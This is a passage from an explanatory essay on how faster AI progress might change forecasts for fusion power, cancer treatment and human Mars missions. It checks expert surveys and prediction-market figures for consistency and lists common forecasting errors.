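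The total is large enough for SpaceX to do both if it wants to. The company expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, about 40 percent of the $93 billion that Artemis has cost since 2012. How soon people reach Mars may therefore depend more on Musk's priorities than on how much money the company has. NASA's and China's Moon programs are less exposed to this competition because governments pay for them, although NASA relies on SpaceX for one of its two landers.

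### Would robots make human landings less urgent?

One practical reason to send people to Mars is that radio signals take roughly 3 to 22 minutes to get there, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. A robot with advanced AI could make its own decisions, and it would need no food, air or trip home. A government that mainly wanted scientific results might then decide that a crewed landing was no longer worth the cost and danger.

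Other reasons to send people would remain. NASA presents its return to the Moon partly as a race with China, and landing a robot wouldn't win that race. Musk wants people to live on Mars, and robots could go first. "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up," Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told Zimmerman. Sending robots first could make the first human landing safer but later. If the crew waited one extra launch window for robots to set up power and fuel supplies, the landing would come 26 months later, a longer delay than the 5 to 16 months that faster research might save.

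Suppose, using invented numbers, that without advanced AI there is an 80 percent chance that someone funds a crewed mission, and a 50 percent chance that a funded mission lands people by 2045. The overall chance of a crewed landing by then is 40 percent. If AI raises a funded mission's chance of landing in time to 65 percent but lowers the chance of funding to 55 percent, the overall chance falls to 36 percent. An uncrewed Starship landing would become more likely in the same world, because AI would speed up the work and robots would give SpaceX more reason to send cargo.

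A Mars settlement depends on robots more than the other milestones do. Moving a million people to Mars over 20 years in ships that carried 100 each would take 10,000 crewed flights, or about 1,100 in each of nine launch windows. At seven tankers per ship, each window would also require nearly 8,000 refueling flights. AI-run factories could build those ships, and robots on Mars could make much of what the settlers would otherwise import. As with fusion's share of world energy, the forecaster should estimate when capable robots will arrive before deciding how far news about AI moves the forecast date for a settlement. But the same robots could run mines and factories on Mars without people, so early AI might bring industry there decades sooner without leading to a human settlement.

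## Checking the result against other forecasts and against itself

The changes to the fusion, cancer and Mars forecasts depend on guesses about how much of the remaining work AI could shorten. A forecaster can compare the changed forecasts with what other people expect if AI advances quickly, and can also check whether their own probabilities contradict each other.

### Expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI

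The tenth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and asked experts about health and growth under different levels of AI progress by 2030. The table shows the median expert's answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Forecast | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
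|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |
| Yearly growth in developing economies in 2050 | 4.4% | – | Close to 6% |

The panel forecast that with rapid AI, deaths from the three diseases would fall by 5.8 percent a year, almost four times as fast as with slow AI, and life expectancy would rise 2.7 times as fast. The cancer section's middle scenario had AI doubling the yearly fall in the death rate, and its fastest had a tenfold speed-up. The panel's answers are much closer to the middle scenario.

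These forecasts are also low given what the rapid scenario assumes. In the scenario's 2025 wording, AI develops new cures for cancer on its own, yet the experts add only 16 years to American lives by 2100. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty. The forecast fall in deaths therefore depends partly on income and health systems, so it does not measure the effect of faster research alone.

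Growth forecasts vary less than the debate about a century of progress in a decade might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. It puts growth under rapid AI progress at about 4 percent a year. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent in 2050.

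A small pilot survey from 2025 helps to show where the disagreement lies. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. This meant that "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent, on how likely this would be if AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month.

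The specialists and superforecasters in the pilot disagreed about the consequences. Both groups also estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' medians were above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent, and assuming a tripling of AI progress did not close the gap. Most specialists took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this, so some of the gap may come from different readings of the same condition. The pilot had so few participants that a few different answers could change the medians, but it shows why two forecasters who expect advanced AI at the same time can still disagree about fusion.

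### Does the panel's scenario question give a probability?

To use the panel's conditional forecasts, a forecaster also needs a probability for each scenario. For instance, if news moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow AI scenario to the rapid one, the forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 would rise by about 2 years.

For the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts estimated what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The report originally misstated the average expert's answer, 23 percent, as the chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario by 2030.

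The blogger titotal showed how much the probability of rapid progress could differ from the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid." Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and that 90 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent will if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or 36 percent. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" would give rapid progress only a 4 percent chance.

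Nobody knows how many panelists realized this, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question by saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. That is fair, but anyone who used 23 percent as the chance of rapid AI progress should replace it. In spring 2026 the institute asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

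Another objection, from a commenter on titotal's article, is that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Metaculus' median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, although its question sets more conditions. If the tenth survey used the same scenarios, the forecasts in its "slow" column already assume a lot of help from AI, so the gap between the columns understates AI's full effect.

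### Metaculus on the five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions whose deadline depends on when AGI arrives. Its fusion question, mentioned earlier, is whether fusion will provide more than 10 percent of the world's energy by five years after AGI. Two others are *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024) and *Five years after AGI, will another spacecraft have overtaken Voyager 1*, which is now the most distant probe from Earth. The later figures for fusion and Voyager come from a list of related questions on the page for *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024).

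| By five years after AGI | Winter 2024–25 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion provides over 10% of world energy | 12% (35 forecasters) | 20% (66) |
| Radical life extension is widely available | 35% (49) | 65% (88) |
| A spacecraft has overtaken Voyager 1 | 2% (26) | 0.8% (40) |

The rise in the fusion figure doesn't show that forecasters came to expect more from AI, because the deadline for fusion also moved. The median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by the end of October. That moved the fusion deadline from about 2035 to 2038, and three more years of ordinary progress would raise the figure a little even if AGI contributed nothing. By mid-2026 the AGI median had moved back to November 2030, which on its own should lower the fusion figure again.

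Voyager's head start is a bottleneck that intelligence can't remove. The probe left Earth in 1977, so a spacecraft launched on the day AGI arrived would have to average more than ten times Voyager's speed to catch it within five years. The low odds of this make sense even for people who expect AGI to design far better engines.

All three questions assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. This assumption hardly affects the Metaculus community's forecasts, because in mid-2026 its members gave only a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. But the organizer of the series put the chance of doom at around 60 percent in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. If all of that risk fell within the five years, a 20 percent chance of fusion given survival would be an 8 percent chance overall.

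### Do the fusion figures fit together?

Metaculus also has a question about the same share of energy that doesn't mention AI, *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* A snapshot, probably from the winter of 2024–25, gives a median of April 2080 and a 25 percent chance by March 2061. These figures seem at first to contradict a 12 percent chance by five years after AGI, which was expected around 2030.

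To test it, let q be the chance of fusion reaching 10 percent by five years after AGI, and assume for now that q is the same whenever AGI comes. If AGI arrives at least five years before some date D, those futures alone guarantee a minimum:

P(fusion at 10% by D) ≥ q × P(AGI by D − 5 years)

For a deadline of March 2061, AGI has to arrive by March 2056. The table shows the minimums for several AGI forecasts. They don't include the 1 percent risk of extinction, which would lower them slightly.

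| AGI forecast | Chance of AGI by March 2056 | Minimum if q is 12% | Minimum if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI certain by then | 100% | 12% | 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | At least 75% | 9% | 15% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | About 48% | 6% | 10% |

Every minimum is below 25 percent, so the figures don't contradict each other. The 12 percent column is the fairer test, since those forecasts date from about the same time as the snapshot. With Metaculus' AGI dates from October 2025, the figures would have contradicted each other if q had been above about 33 percent.

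The AGI and fusion forecasts still look odd together. The autumn 2025 figures gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by June 2033. With a q of 20 percent, that implies at least a 10 percent chance that fusion would supply a tenth of the world's energy by June 2038. But in September 2025, Metaculus members gave only a 25 percent chance that it would supply even 0.1 percent by August 2040, according to the related questions on *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020). At today's energy use, supplying 0.1 percent would take about 50 plants of 400 megawatts, and supplying 10 percent would take about 5,000. If both forecasts were right, then in at least two-fifths of the futures with 50 plants by August 2040, the world would already have had 5,000 by June 2038.

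The most likely explanation is that q depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2060, for example, fusion may already be widespread. Suppose q is 5 percent if AGI arrives before June 2033 and 35 percent if it arrives later. The average is still 20 percent, but the minimum for June 2038 falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. Forecasters should therefore adjust the Metaculus figure before applying it to a particular AGI date.

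Even so, 20 percent is high compared with the estimates in the fusion section. Without robots, those estimates put the 10 percent milestone in 2077, close to Metaculus' median of 2080. If AGI came in 2033, the remaining 44 years of work would have to be done in five, so k would have to be 0.11 or less. But the highest value of f in that section was 70 percent, which keeps k above 0.3 however fast AI works. Metaculus members also expected the world to use 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy five years after AGI, about 2.4 times today's use, and supplying a tenth of that would take about 12,000 fusion plants.

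The estimate built from a list of steps deserves more weight than 66 people's answers to a question with a moving deadline. But it puts the probability of a very high f at zero, which is too confident. A forecaster could put that probability at a few percent instead.

Forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold also provide a check on the baseline for the first plant. Among 32 Metaculus forecasters, the median date for a reactor to release at least as much energy as it draws from the grid was October 2043. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 71 percent chance that a reactor would run for 24 hours at engineering breakeven before 2040. A 24-hour run is a harder test than a single successful pulse, so the two groups disagree more than their dates suggest. The baseline median of 2040 lies between the two forecasts.

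### Life extension, cancer and Mars

The medical figures are less consistent with each other. In October 2025, Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020) showed a 58 percent chance of treatments that add 25 years or more to the average lifespan. If "radical life extension" meant the same thing, a 65 percent chance of it by five years after AGI would fit that forecast only if the chance of AGI by 2062 were at most 89 percent. That is possible, but it leaves almost no room for life extension without AGI. The expert panel's forecast is far more cautious. Even with rapid AI progress, its median for American life expectancy in 2100 is only 16 years above today's.

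Manifold has one of the few matched pairs of forecasts with and without AGI. In June 2026, Accrue's *Daniel Eth*, a copy of that trader's Manifold markets, showed a 46 percent chance of a cure for aging by 2050 if AGI arrives by then and 15 percent if it doesn't. About 30 people traded in each of these two markets. At those prices, a 10-point rise in the chance of AGI should raise the chance of a cure by about 3 points. In January 2025, a related-questions list on *When will at least 5% of the world population be undergoing treatments* showed a 38 percent chance of a cure with no condition. Combined with the two conditional forecasts, that implies a 74 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Manifold's own forecast in April 2025 was a 90 percent chance of AGI by 2048, which would make the overall chance of a cure 43 percent. The gap between 38 and 43 percent doesn't show that the forecasts are inconsistent,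 because prices from three different months can easily differ by 5 points.

Manifold's market *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* also has a title that doesn't match its rules. It stood at 19 percent, but it resolves to "No" if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, so it measures the chance that AGI arrives by then and aging is cured by 2040. A trader pointed out that a true conditional market would cancel all bets if AGI didn't arrive by that date. If AGI by 2030 had a 40 percent chance, 19 percent would imply a 47.5 percent chance of a cure given AGI by 2030.

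In April 2025, Manifold traders gave AGI a 74 percent chance before 2035. They also gave a cure for cancer 33 percent and a human on Mars 32 percent. As with fusion, these odds put almost no limit on how strongly either outcome is linked to AI. The chance of a Mars landing given AGI could be anywhere from 8 to 43 percent, and the chance of a cancer cure from 9 to 45 percent. The Mars odds are also out of date, because SpaceX has since postponed its Mars plans.

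The cancer odds contradict each other. Manifold's *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2026?* lists a 33 percent chance before 2035 but only 27 percent before 2036. Any cure before 2035 is also a cure before 2036, so the second figure shouldn't be lower. A trader could bet 27 cents on "yes" for 2036 and 67 cents on "no" for 2035, a total of 94 cents, and get back at least a dollar whatever happened. Such gaps survive where few people trade and the prize is play money. A forecaster who finds one should not use either number until the contradiction is fixed.

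### Scoring conditional forecasts

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives fusion by 2036 a 45 percent chance if AI comes by 2031. If both happen on time, the score is 0.55², or 0.30. If AI comes by 2031 but fusion doesn't come by 2036, the score is 0.45², or 0.20. If AI doesn't come by 2031, the forecast gets no score.

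One result proves very little anyway. Say two people answer many such questions, one always with 45 percent and the other always with 25 percent, and 45 is right. TheTbetter forecaster scores better by an average of only 0.04 per question, while luck moves the difference by about 0.20 on each one. It would take around 100 independent results to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If the AI condition comes true for only 30 percent of the questions, they would need to answer more than 300.

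Few forecasters will answer that many questions about fusion, so they need earlier evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI can shorten 20 or 50 percent of the remaining work. By 2029, a reactor-wall team might use AI to avoid a year-long radiation test. The forecaster gives this a 40 percent chance if the 50 percent share is right and a 10 percent chance if the 20 percent share is right. If the team succeeds, the forecaster should raise the chance of the higher share from 50 to 80 percent, and if it fails, lower it to 40. With the pass-throughs from the fusion section, AI arriving three years earlier would then move the first plant by 14 months after a success and 10 months after a failure, compared with 11 months before the outcome was known.

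The forecaster should write down these expectations before the result is known, and define the test carefully. When NIF reached plasma gain in December 2022, Metaculus had a question open on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition. Metaculus closed the question that month as "ambiguous", so its members got no score for their forecasts, which had a last median of March 2024.

### The record of long-range forecasts

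Forecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions than on short-term ones. For that reason, the organizer of the Metaculus series advised people in its announcement to defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitical questions, but to examine the reasoning behind some long-term forecasts before giving them much weight.

The largest recent test covers only three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields did about equally well overall. This gives no reason to trust one group over the other on fusion in 2040, and people who forecast accurately over three years may not do so over twenty.

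The cases in earlier sections suggest that the direction of the error depends on the technology. Recent forecasts have predicted AI advances too late, while forecasts of fusion plants and Mars missions have been too early. These examples can't provide an error rate, because writers tend to pick memorable cases.

Someone who moves AI earlier because past forecasts underestimated the pace of progress should also check whether the fusion baseline is too early. In the simple model with a pass-through of 0.45, moving AI three years earlier brings fusion forward by 16 months. If, without AI, the project would also take three years longer than expected, fusion moves back by 20 months, for a net delay of about four months.

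### Errors to check for

- **Different kinds of AI.** The news concerns AI that can do AI research, but the conditional forecast assumes AI that can do most research in every field.
- **Counting AI twice.** The baseline comes from a market or survey that had already reacted to the news.
- **"And" in place of "if".** A market's rules require both events, so its price is lower than the conditional probability.
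- **Impossible sequences.** The chance of an event falls as the deadline gets later, or a harder milestone is more likely than an easier one that must come first.
- **Moving deadlines.** "Five years after AGI" refers to a different year after each change in the AGI forecast.
- **Mixed dates.** An old answer to *When will a spacecraft overtake Voyager-1 in distance from the Sun?* gave a 25 percent chance by May 2036. Metaculus had closed that question to new predictions years before its members gave 2 percent for five years after AGI, so the gap may only reflect a change of opinion.
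- **The wrong share of the work.** The forecaster estimated f for the whole project and not for the part that will remain when AI arrives.
- **Correlation used as effect.** A funder treats the whole gap between two conditional forecasts as something that faster AI would cause.

### Observations that should change the forecast

| Observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers confirm a large acceleration at several AI companies | The chance of early AI |
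| Governments or companies agree on a long pause, or the evidence behind an AI forecast turns out to be wrong | The chance of early AI and every change that followed from it |
| SPARC reaches plasma gain in 2027, or misses that date by a year or more | The fusion baseline, but f only if AI clearly made the difference |
| AI predictions replace long materials tests, and later measurements confirm them | f for fusion |
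| More recently designed drugs succeed in Phase II | The success rate for cancer drugs |
| Total drug development time falls for several years | f for cancer drugs |
| SpaceX moves propellant between two ships, or misses the launch window around New Year 2029 | The Mars baseline |
| Robots build factories or power plants with little human labor | The arrival date for robots, and with it fusion's share of world energy and a Mars settlement |
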